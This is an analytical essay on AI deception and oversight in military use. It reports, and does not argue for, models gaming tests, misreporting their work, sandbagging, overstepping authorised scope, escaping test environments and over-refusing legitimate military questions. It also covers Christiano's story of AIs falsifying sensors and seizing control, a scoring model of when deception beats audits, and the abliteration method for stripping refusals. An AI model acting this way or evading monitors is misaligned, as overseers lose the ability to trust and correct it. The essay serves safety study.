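Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes how a whole society, including its armed forces, could come to depend on systems that conceal their failures. It is informal fiction, part of his attempt to think through what would happen if alignment turned out to be hard.

At first, machine learning runs factories and warehouses. Defence contractors use it to design drones, and the Pentagon uses it to help decide what equipment to buy and how to deploy it. Everyone expects automated systems to manage the drones in fast battles, because people will not be able to follow what is happening. At this stage, the arrangement still makes sense to the people in charge.

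Then investors and the military lose the ability to judge the systems' choices. They can't say why one robot design is better than another, or foresee a war in which each side shoots down billions of drones and disrupts the other's communications. They can still judge the systems by results, so investors check their account balances, and the military checks whether American cities stay safe in its elaborate war games.

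Early failures include a financial adviser that puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme and a factory that colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as corrupted communications make everything there look fine. The drones are scored on the news from the city, so they still do well.

To fix these problems, the military stops relying on communications from the city alone and adds satellites and other indicators. When people discover a fraud later, trainers apply a large penalty, and the systems learn to avoid anything that will look suspicious a year later. People also audit the auditors and install a hundred cameras where there used to be one. These measures work for a long time because keeping the city safe is the simplest way to make it look safe to that many independent sensors.

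The fixes depend on people who can build new sensors and judge whether they work, and machines gradually take over both jobs. Automated contractors build an army that its commanders do not understand. Cities need automated defences against criminal drones, and residents know only that they end up fairly safe. If someone suspects that a factory is making weapons, they can only find out by asking another AI system. Depending on their training, some watchdog systems always warn of danger and others always reassure, so nobody can tell real warnings from false ones. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant.

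Eventually, the methods for detecting problems fail, and no report shows the failure. AI systems break into the sensors or destroy them, seize the data centres, and replace the training data with data that always shows good results. They stop or kill the people who try to intervene.

Christiano wrote that in the story alignment is somewhat harder, society more competent, and the outcome worse than he thought likely. He assumed that the systems generalise "correctly", meaning they keep trying to make things look good to people and do not acquire some unrelated goal. He later called this one of the story's least realistic parts. The story also assumes that AI is so useful over long tasks that nobody can compete without it, and that the world changes beyond recognition in about three years. He thought the danger would be significantly smaller if change were slower, mostly because people would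 have time to solve the problems.

In the discussion that followed, one reader asked why no inspection system would expose the plot to earn a large reward. Christiano replied that the story works only if people cannot see the plans' harm even after someone points it out. If an inspector could demonstrate the harm in a way people understood, the plot would fail. The requirement that the harm stay hidden is demanding, and the loss of a city would not normally meet it, because the inhabitants would notice.

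Another reader pointed out that the story has war games but no wars. Christiano replied that he had extrapolated from the recent absence of major wars, and that the dangerous period is short. A real war could expose such systems earlier than in the story, though the military might learn of the problem only by being defeated. The same reader thought the story's society was implausibly competent, and Christiano partly agreed. In a less competent society, AI systems would commit obvious fraud much earlier, and people might fail to correct even that.

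Christiano also said in the discussion that people in the story use these systems because they are often useful despite being misaligned, and because nobody knows how to build aligned systems that are equally useful.

### When deception earns a higher score

A small model shows when concealment pays. Let V be the true value of what a system does, D the error it can induce in the measurement, and M the score its overseers see:

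M = V + D

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest plan for defending the city has V = 80 and D = 0, so it scores 80. Under a deceptive plan, the system neglects the districts with few sensors and falsifies the reports from them. This plan has V = 20 and D = 75, so it scores 95. Training that rewards the higher score favours the deceptive plan, even though that plan protects the city far less well. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical analysis of training on human feedback, calls this "deceptive inflation". It also explores a partial remedy, a training procedure that models what the human evaluators believe.

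Now add an audit that catches the deceptive plan with probability p and deducts 100 points when it does. On average, the deceptive plan scores 95 − 100p. The honest plan wins only if

95 − 100p < 80, so p > 0.15

The overseers can also raise the penalty. If it is 1,000 points, a detection chance above 1.5% is enough to make the deceptive plan lose. They could instead reduce D, as the satellites do in Christiano's story. If the deceptive plan could add less than 60 points of error, it would lose even without an audit.

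So far, the audit never accuses an honest plan. In war, honest reports often contradict each other because of smoke, jamming or haste. If the audit wrongly flags the honest plan with probability q, that plan scores 80 − 100q on average, and the condition becomes

p − q > 0.15

An audit that catches 60% of deceptive plans but also flags 50% of honest ones fails, because deceptive plans average 35 points and honest ones average 30.

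The value of p also depends on how capable the system is, because it can choose among many ways to deceive.

| Plan | True value V | Induced error D | Chance of detection p | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80 | 0 | – | 80 |
| Crude deception | 20 | 75 | 0.50 | 45 |
| Careful deception | 20 | 75 | 0.05 | 90 |

A system that can find only crude deceptions, which the audit is likely to catch, does best by being honest. A more capable system finds a careful deception that the audit is likely to miss, so it deceives its overseers under the same audit. Overseers who have caught half of the deceptions they know about may therefore overrate their audit, since a capable system will look for the method they are least likely to catch.

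Detection may get harder for other reasons too. Fewer people can check the work of a more capable system, and the system can better predict what an auditor will look at. If militaries respond by using AI auditors, those may share the blind spots of the systems they audit. In his 2023 talk, Christiano adds that penalties may teach a system to behave well, or only to avoid the kinds of bad behaviour that people detect. Either lesson would prevent further penalties, and he considers it unclear which one training would produce.

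But p need not fall, because auditors improve too. In the discussion of his story, Christiano argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. Greater capability can also make honest plans more valuable. If the system becomes good enough to raise the honest plan's value from 80 to 96, that plan is worth more than the deceptive one even without an audit. The incentive to conceal is therefore strongest on tasks that the system cannot yet do well.

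### Body counts and hamlet ratings in Vietnam

Armed forces had this problem long before they had AI. The Vietnam War had no front line whose movement could show who was winning, so US commanders measured progress partly by the number of enemy dead. Officers' careers could depend on this count, which they could raise by fighting well, but also by exaggerating or counting dead civilians as enemies.

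During Operation Speedy Express, which began in the Mekong Delta in December 1968, the US 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. The division explained that it had killed many of them at night or from the air, and that many guerrillas carried no weapons. Its commander moved up to a larger command. An internal army investigation later concluded that there might have been between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian casualties. For *The War Managers* (1977), the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed army generals who had served in Vietnam, and most of those who answered said the body count was often inflated.

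The Hamlet Evaluation System measured control of the countryside. From 1967, American advisers gave each hamlet a monthly grade from A (most secure) to E, with V for those under Viet Cong control. At the end of 1967, the ratings placed about two thirds of South Vietnam's population in relatively secure areas. A few weeks later, the Tet offensive struck towns and cities across the country.

In a revised version in 1970, the advisers answered factual questions, and a computer turned the answers into a grade using weights that the advisers did not see. In the model's terms, this reduced D, because it is hard to aim for a grade without knowing how the answers are weighted. But the advisers still got many of their facts from local officials, who had their own reasons to report progress.

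In these cases people, not machines, responded to a measure that their superiors rewarded, and the superiors received reports that gave them reason to be satisfied. Soldiers who knew the truth could talk to journalists or investigators, but an automated force that writes its own reports may have no such witnesses. However, software can keep a complete log of its actions, which a rifle company cannot, though the log helps only if the system cannot alter it.

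### Why damage assessment in war is a weak check

After an attack, militaries try to establish what it achieved, a process called *battle damage assessment*. Under US doctrine, they first assess the physical damage, then whether the target still functions, and finally the effect on the wider system it belongs to. Each of these is harder to observe than the one before. A satellite picture can show a hole in a factory's roof, but not whether the machines underneath still work or whether the enemy has moved production elsewhere.

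The enemy usually controls the territory where the evidence is and has good reason to falsify it. After the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO credited its aircraft with successful strikes on 93 Yugoslav tanks. Newsweek reported in 2000 that US Air Force investigators on the ground had found only 14 destroyed tanks. NATO defended its figure, which also drew on other evidence, and argued that Yugoslav forces had removed wrecks. Those forces had also set out decoys. The number remained in dispute even though investigators had access to the territory after the war.

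Militaries can also struggle to assess results on friendly territory. During the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriot batteries had intercepted 41 of 42 Scud missiles. An army general later told Congress that "intercepted" meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditing agency, found the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. Many of the others may also have succeeded, but nobody had collected the data needed to tell. An AI system whose training rewarded interceptions in the general's sense would have learned to make Patriots cross paths with Scuds, whether or not they destroyed the warheads.

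When the same AI system selects targets and assesses the results, it may repeat its own errors. If it mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, it may then record the wreck as a destroyed launcher. The two judgements agree, but the second is not an independent check. The pictures used for the assessment may also not show civilians under the rubble.

Investigators who visit the site later can find much of this, and in Christiano's story such late discoveries help keep the systems honest. In a war, these discoveries may come only after thousands more strikes, or never if the enemy keeps the territory.

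### How often frontier models cheat or exceed their authority

How often a model cheats depends heavily on the task. In June 2025 METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 0.7% of its attempts on one set of tasks and about 30% on another, where it could see exactly how the scoring worked. A single rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model would behave in military work, where it may be able to see more or less of how it is scored.

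Newer models have improved in some respects. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Across more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

But GPT-6 Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The new model has more control over that text and puts less incriminating information into it. When OpenAI told it to avoid detection, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors.

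OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

The same model had become better at complex work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was also less likely to stop before finishing a task, but would sometimes turn to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it work past obstacles. Commanders would want the same persistence from an agent that loses its communications link, with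 the same risk that it would exceed its permitted scope.

OpenAI kept the underlying model for future versions and planned to find the cause of the problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The later GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Such an omission is a mild form of D. For example, a planning assistant could report that a convoy's route is ready without mentioning that one of the bridges is down.

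### Whether observed failures are crude and get caught

These findings also support a more reassuring view, because the failures on record are mostly crude, developers find them, and none resembles the undetectable plots at the end of Christiano's story. OpenAI noticed GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour before the public could use the model. Its evidence that GPT-6 Astra can escape monitoring comes largely from tests in which it told the model to try, and it found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. Serious flags also became less frequent from one model to the next.

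The trouble with this argument is that people can count only the failures they catch. If monitors caught 50 incidents, the true total is about 100 at a detection rate of 50%, but about 1,000 at a rate of 5%. Developers can estimate the detection rate by planting deceptions and counting how many the monitors find. OpenAI has run similar tests in which models were instructed to evade monitors, and the monitors missed some of the attempts.

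The fall in serious flags is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved 200 times and monitors caught half the cases, producing 100 flags. GPT-6 Astra would receive 50 flags if it misbehaved half as often and monitors still caught half the cases, or if it misbehaved just as often and monitors caught only a quarter. OpenAI's other alignment tests also improved, so at least part of the decline is probably real, but a drop in flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour when the model has become harder to monitor. Tests are also harder to interpret if a model recognises that it is probably being tested. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

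Christiano suggested in a 2023 talk that a decline in crude failures would be hard to interpret. A system that understands how people investigate would treat half-hearted deception as a mistake and stop attempting it. People would then see a few crude incidents followed by good behaviour, whether the system had become honest or had learned to avoid detection.

Developers also discovered some failures too late to stop them, though investigating an intrusion afterwards can prevent the next one. Engadget reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged several other incidents in which its models had left their test environments and entered outside websites and services. It also found more than 50 cases in which agents had posted users' images to photo-sharing sites. Rai notes that the company was still reviewing its models' actions and expected it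 might find more.

The reassuring view is strongest where someone can check the result independently and without time pressure, as with a translated message or an order for spare parts. It is much weaker for strikes and air defence. OpenAI could rerun its tests, read the logs and postpone a release, but a command cannot repeat a raid to check what happened, the enemy may hold the evidence, and the system has to be ready before the next attack.

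## How models behave when adapted to or tested on military tasks

Developers train commercial language models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Military work can require a model to keep secrets, mislead an enemy and support the use of force. An armed force that adopts such a model must either change some of the model's trained behaviour or accept that it will refuse some legitimate work. But changing the model could weaken behaviour that commanders rely on, such as telling them the truth.

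### Deception that must stop at the enemy

CNAS points out that national security work conflicts with all three traits. A model may have to withhold information from a user who lacks the right clearance, deceive others to protect an operation, or help apply force selectively.

In the hypothetical city, the air-defence system might send out false radar signals to mislead the attacker about where the launchers are. It might also refuse to give an allied visitor the launchers' true positions. But when the commander asks how many interceptors remain, it has to give her the right number. Training therefore has to teach the model whom it may deceive and on whose authority, rather than simply penalise every false statement.

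Armed forces already expect people to keep secrets, deceive and break rules only in authorised contexts, and CNAS argues that AI systems will need to do the same. Even a small amount of deception in unauthorised contexts could do damage. If the city's system sent its own side 10,000 messages a day and 0.1% of them were deceptive (both numbers are invented), its commanders would receive about ten false reports a day among 9,990 honest ones.

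CNAS also suspects that misalignment may be more likely in military use. War produces situations unlike those a model was trained on, and the enemy tries to create more of them. Stories about military AI turning on its operators are also common in the text that models learn from. But CNAS acknowledges that researchers have done little to test whether military settings make models misbehave more.

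### When narrow training changes wider behaviour

The best-known evidence that bad behaviour learned in one area can spread to others comes from programming. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues took finished models and trained them further, or fine-tuned them, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. The users in the examples had not asked for insecure code, and the assistant did not warn them. Afterwards, the models also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight questions the researchers had selected, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

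According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), neither of the experiment's two control groups developed the wider misbehaviour. One group of models was trained on secure code, and the other on insecure code that users had requested for a harmless educational purpose. The stated purpose of the code therefore seems to have made the difference.

That is encouraging for armed forces, because their training examples can show who gave an order and why it was lawful. But real military records may leave this out. A log of strikes might list each target, weapon and result but not the legal review beforehand, so a model trained on it would learn from violence with no sign that anyone had authorised it.

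Researchers disagree about why the behaviour spreads. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that training on insecure code erodes a model's earlier alignment training. *Follow the Gradient* summarises another explanation, that different kinds of harmful training lead to the same internal pattern of general misalignment because training reaches that pattern more easily than a narrow one. If erosion is the main cause, heavy fine-tuning on military work might weaken a model's honesty even when every example is clearly authorised. Clear authorisation should help more if the main cause is the shared pattern. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the two explanations rest on different data and models, so nobody can yet test them against each other.

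The training data also affects how a model misbehaves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to make directly harmful recommendations.

A model that learns to cheat can also start to misbehave in other ways. In an experiment Anthropic reported in November 2025, its researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also became more likely to sabotage work, deceive people and cooperate with malicious requests. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. After standard safety training, the model behaved well on prompts like those used in that training, but CNAS notes that it remained misaligned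 on other tasks.

Anthropic also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated almost every time it could. According to CNAS, this is because a model that is allowed to cheat does not learn to break rules in general. Developers can then deal with the cheating itself through the instructions they give the model when it is in use.

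An armed force could try the same approach with authorised deception, by training a model on examples in which it misleads an enemy only when a commander has ordered it to. The permission would have to be narrow, because a model that learned that deception is generally acceptable might deceive its commander too. The remedy also did not stop the cheating, so an air-defence system that had learned to intercept missiles over the villages might keep doing so, even if the habit did not make it deceptive in other tasks.

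The coding experiments are only indirect evidence about weapons work. They most closely resemble offensive cyber operations, where a model may learn to write code that harms the people who run it. An air-defence command couldn't learn from the experiments how often a model trained to rank targets would deceive its own side, or whether it would at all.

### Removing refusals for military users

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models decline legitimate military questions. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and therefore has an interest in showing that general-purpose models serve soldiers badly. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that they thought a model might treat as unsafe.

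Among 31 public models, DeepSeek R1 answered the most questions (66.7%) and GPT-5 Nano the fewest (1.5%). Claude 4.5 Opus answered 39.2% and GPT-5.2 answered 4.2%. The veterans chose questions likely to cause refusals, so the results do not show how often models would refuse a soldier's questions in ordinary work.

A refusal makes a model less useful, but the soldier knows that she has no answer. She may not notice when a model deflects by giving a vague reply or changing the subject, as MiniMax M2 did on 21.3% of the questions.

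FitzGerald and colleagues then reduced refusals in EdgeRunner 20B, a military model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with a method called abliteration. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through the model, averaged its internal activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is a direction r̂ that is associated with refusing. They then changed the weight matrices W that write to the model's main internal channel:

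W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

The changed matrices can no longer produce any output along r̂, so the model refuses less. In practice, software searched for how strongly to apply the change in each layer. The table shows the original model and four altered versions, with changes in score relative to the original.

| Veterans' questions answered | Military tasks, average | General tasks, average | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
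| 3.0% (original model) | – | – | – |
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% | −13.0% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% | −15.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% | −17.3% |
| 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% | −21.8% |

Most of the refusals can be removed with little loss in scores, but removing the rest lowers scores much more, and past a certain point the model answers fewer questions. The losses also vary widely by subject. In the version that answered 93.1% of the questions, scores fell by 28% on personnel questions and by 4% on cyber questions.

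Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model accepts popular misconceptions, fell sharply even for the version whose other scores barely changed. A commander could trust that model's answers less, though the drop does not mean it would lie to her. When the researchers examined failures by hand, they found that heavily altered models reasoned at the same length as before but were wrong more often, which makes them more unreliable in the terms used here.

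The tests measured refusals and accuracy, so they can't show whether the altered model also became more deceptive or more likely to exceed its orders. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* treats weakened refusals and emergent misalignment as distinct failures. A model could therefore lose its refusals and stay honest with its users, so an armed force would have to test for both failures.

FitzGerald and colleagues consider abliteration a stopgap. They recommend training military models from an earlier stage without the data that teaches refusals on military subjects, while keeping other safety behaviour. It is uncertain whether developers can remove these refusals without affecting other safety behaviour, because narrow training had broad effects in the coding experiments.

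Keeping a model's refusals would not be a reliable safeguard either. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models declined when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. But when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game about a fictional resource, all nine models in the experiment took part.

### Escalation in simulated crises

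Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first large experiments of this kind in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each game, one model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days and chose among 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and ran each simulation ten times. All five escalated early, and most did little to de-escalate even when the game began without a conflict. The researchers suggested that the models had learned from scholarship that focuses more on how countries escalate than on how they de-escalate, but did not test this explanation.

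GPT-4-Base escalated more than the other models. It was also the only one not trained on human feedback, which developers use to make models helpful and harmless. This suggests that ordinary alignment training may restrain escalation, and that armed forces could lose some of this restraint if they remove that training. The evidence is weak, because GPT-4-Base also differed from the other models in how well it followed instructions.

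In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident. The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of escalation.

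| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model appeared 14 times, counting a game against itself as two appearances, so a single appearance changes a percentage by about seven points. GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times because of a simulated accident after it had chosen a less extreme nuclear action. Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war once. No model made a concession, even when losing, though eight of the available options involved one.

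GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons far more often when the game had a deadline. In open-ended games, it used them in 17% of its appearances and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, a command that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have expected far more restraint than the model showed under time pressure.

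These results are not clear evidence of misalignment. The game rewarded territorial gains, and in some scenarios a leader was told that its opportunity might not come again. A model that used nuclear weapons to win may have been pursuing the objective it was given. A real government would also want to avoid nuclear war, but the game's scoring did not include that aim. GPT-5.2 would have disappointed such a government in both kinds of game, because it lost when it was restrained and used nuclear weapons when it won.

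The models also deceived each other. When stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announced intentions 84% of the time. At higher levels of escalation, it went further than it had announced in 60–70% of cases. An armed force might want a model to mislead opponents this way. The models had no superiors in the game, so the game could not show whether they would deceive their own side.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a separate 2025 simulation study that tested obedience more directly in 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o1. Some models deceived without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not eliminate the problem. Changing how the models are scored would not make disobeying a direct order acceptable to a commander.

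Payne's games had no human players for comparison, but Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to both 214 national security experts and language models. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their responses. Human experts are an imperfect standard, because they often disagree and none has fought a nuclear war.

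### Different answers to the same question

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at CSIS and the data company Scale AI, tested seven models with single questions instead of games. It used 400 scenarios and varied the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended more forceful action to the United States and the United Kingdom than to China and Russia.

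Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, then asked eight newer models about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers. Almost all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers. On average, models chose threats or use in about 10% of answers when advising the United States and 31% when advising North Korea. This difference between countries may partly reflect real doctrine, since some states openly rely on the threat of early nuclear use.

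The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. If a model proposes a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an officer who asks once has an 80% chance of missing it.

Some of the escalation in these experiments may therefore reflect unreliability, since a model that changes its answer from run to run is not consistently pursuing an objective. DeepSeek had one of the highest rates of nuclear answers, but 78% of those answers were to questions where it chose a non-nuclear option in another run. However, Gemini chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, even though its answers were the most consistent.

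Telling a model that it is being tested also changes its answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military victims, and the economic cost. In half the trials, he added one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing.

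The sentence also changed what influenced the models most. The chance of success mattered most for 17 models without it, and civilian victims mattered most for 12 with it. The change came mainly from the models giving less weight to success and public support, while the weight they gave to civilian victims hardly changed on average. Chupilkin told the models about the test, so his results do not show how they behave when they recognise a test by themselves. But a military that announced the purpose of its test in the prompt could approve a model for priorities that the model would not apply in use.

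### Whether artificial games predict military systems

Armed forces would normally give a chatbot detailed instructions, their own documents and a limited set of tools, rather than ask an unmodified one to act as head of state. Staff officers would read its proposals before anyone acted on them. Jensen and colleagues accept that such a system may behave differently from the models they tested. Their questions also left out many options a real adviser could suggest, such as consulting allies or gathering more information.

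Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether simple configuration changes would reduce escalation. They reran the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Reducing the randomness of its answers to almost zero cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to consider ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57%. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

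The original setup produced an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per country, or about six across ten games with eight countries each. The de-escalation prompt reduced the number to zero. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

Their experiment shows that the alarming rates in such games depend on how the model is configured. It does not show that the configured model would serve a military well, because some escalation remained under every setting and the researchers did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives. A prompt that makes a model more peaceful could also make it lose, as the restrained GPT-5.2 did in Payne's open-ended games. Prompts can also make a model more aggressive. In the nuclear benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic strike raised DeepSeek's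 rate of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points.

Staff officers would also catch some failures more easily than others. They would almost certainly notice a proposal to launch a nuclear strike without cause and could reject it. They would find it harder to notice that a model listed a nuclear threat among its options more often for one country than for another, or that it gave less weight to civilian deaths than it had in testing. Each proposal could look reasonable on its own, and the commander could be satisfied with all of them.

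Good performance in one set of exercises gives a commander little reason to accept a model's advice on escalation, because deadlines, wording and repetition alone changed the models' choices too much. The games also give little reason to conclude that every military use is unsafe, because none of them tested translation, maintenance or a system that recommends air-defence engagements within fixed limits.

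A more informative experiment would give the same crises to experienced staffs with and without the configured system, repeat them under time pressure, and record whether each staff achieved its aims and whether it broke any of its government's limits. Jensen and colleagues call for part of this work, including collecting experts' answers to their scenarios and studying how people and models make decisions together.

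## What human supervisors can catch

A staff officer who reviews an AI system's proposals can stop a bad one before anyone acts on it. But her approval may not be enough to ensure control, as witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. It works as a check only under four conditions:

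- She has time to examine the proposal.
- She has information that does not come from the system or from the same source the system used.
- She has the authority to refuse, and her superiors accept refusals.
- She has a workable alternative if she does refuse.

In the hypothetical city, an officer who doubts that a radar track is a missile could get independent information by asking the civilian control tower whether an airliner is off course. But she has little authority in practice if her superior counts interceptions and demands an explanation for every refusal. And if no crew can take over from the system, refusing an interception means letting the object fly on.

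### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry traced the first shootdown step by step.

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile battery tracked it. The battery's software compared the jet's flight with stored criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The Tornado met the criteria, so the battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

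The inquiry found that the criteria were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach other units only through a neighbouring battery. The crew had trained mainly to recognise threats, not false alarms.

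On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that crews were keeping their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado. When the supposed missile appeared, an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired at once without an order to fire.

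The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile (a hypothetical rate), about four of every 13 missile symbols would have represented friendly aircraft. A crew that knew this would have had reason to doubt any single missile symbol.

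The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, and a minute might have been enough to call someone with a wider view of the airspace. They mainly lacked independent information, because the symbol and the unanswered query both came from their own equipment. Holding fire was also a poor alternative, since they could have been killed if the symbol had been right.

In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that a similar alarm was false. A satellite warning system had reported five US missiles on their way, but Petrov expected a real first strike to involve far more, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He had only minutes to decide, but both the radar and his expectations about a first strike were independent of the satellites.

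### Experiments on people who take a machine's advice

Accidents rarely show how often people accept wrong advice, because nobody counts the cases in which they reject it. Experiments can measure this, since the researchers decide which advice is wrong.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent also mattered.

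A brief introduction to AI could therefore make officers worse supervisors than no introduction. The experiment does not prove this, because it compared people who already knew different amounts about AI and did not train anyone.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated a drone operator's choices. Participants looked at images, decided whether each target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's randomly chosen opinion. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in another. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

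In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues found that wrong advice misled people more when they received it before forming their own judgement. A command could therefore ask reviewers to record their own view first, but this is not a reliable remedy, because most of Holbrook's participants still deferred to the AI after doing so.

Neither experiment tested professionals, and few published experiments count the errors that trained targeting officers catch. Radiologists are a useful comparison because, like imagery analysts, they look for small signs in pictures. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system.

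| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the advice was wrong, experience more than doubled the share of correct answers, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time. The average accuracy under good advice, about 80%, did not reveal this difference between the groups.

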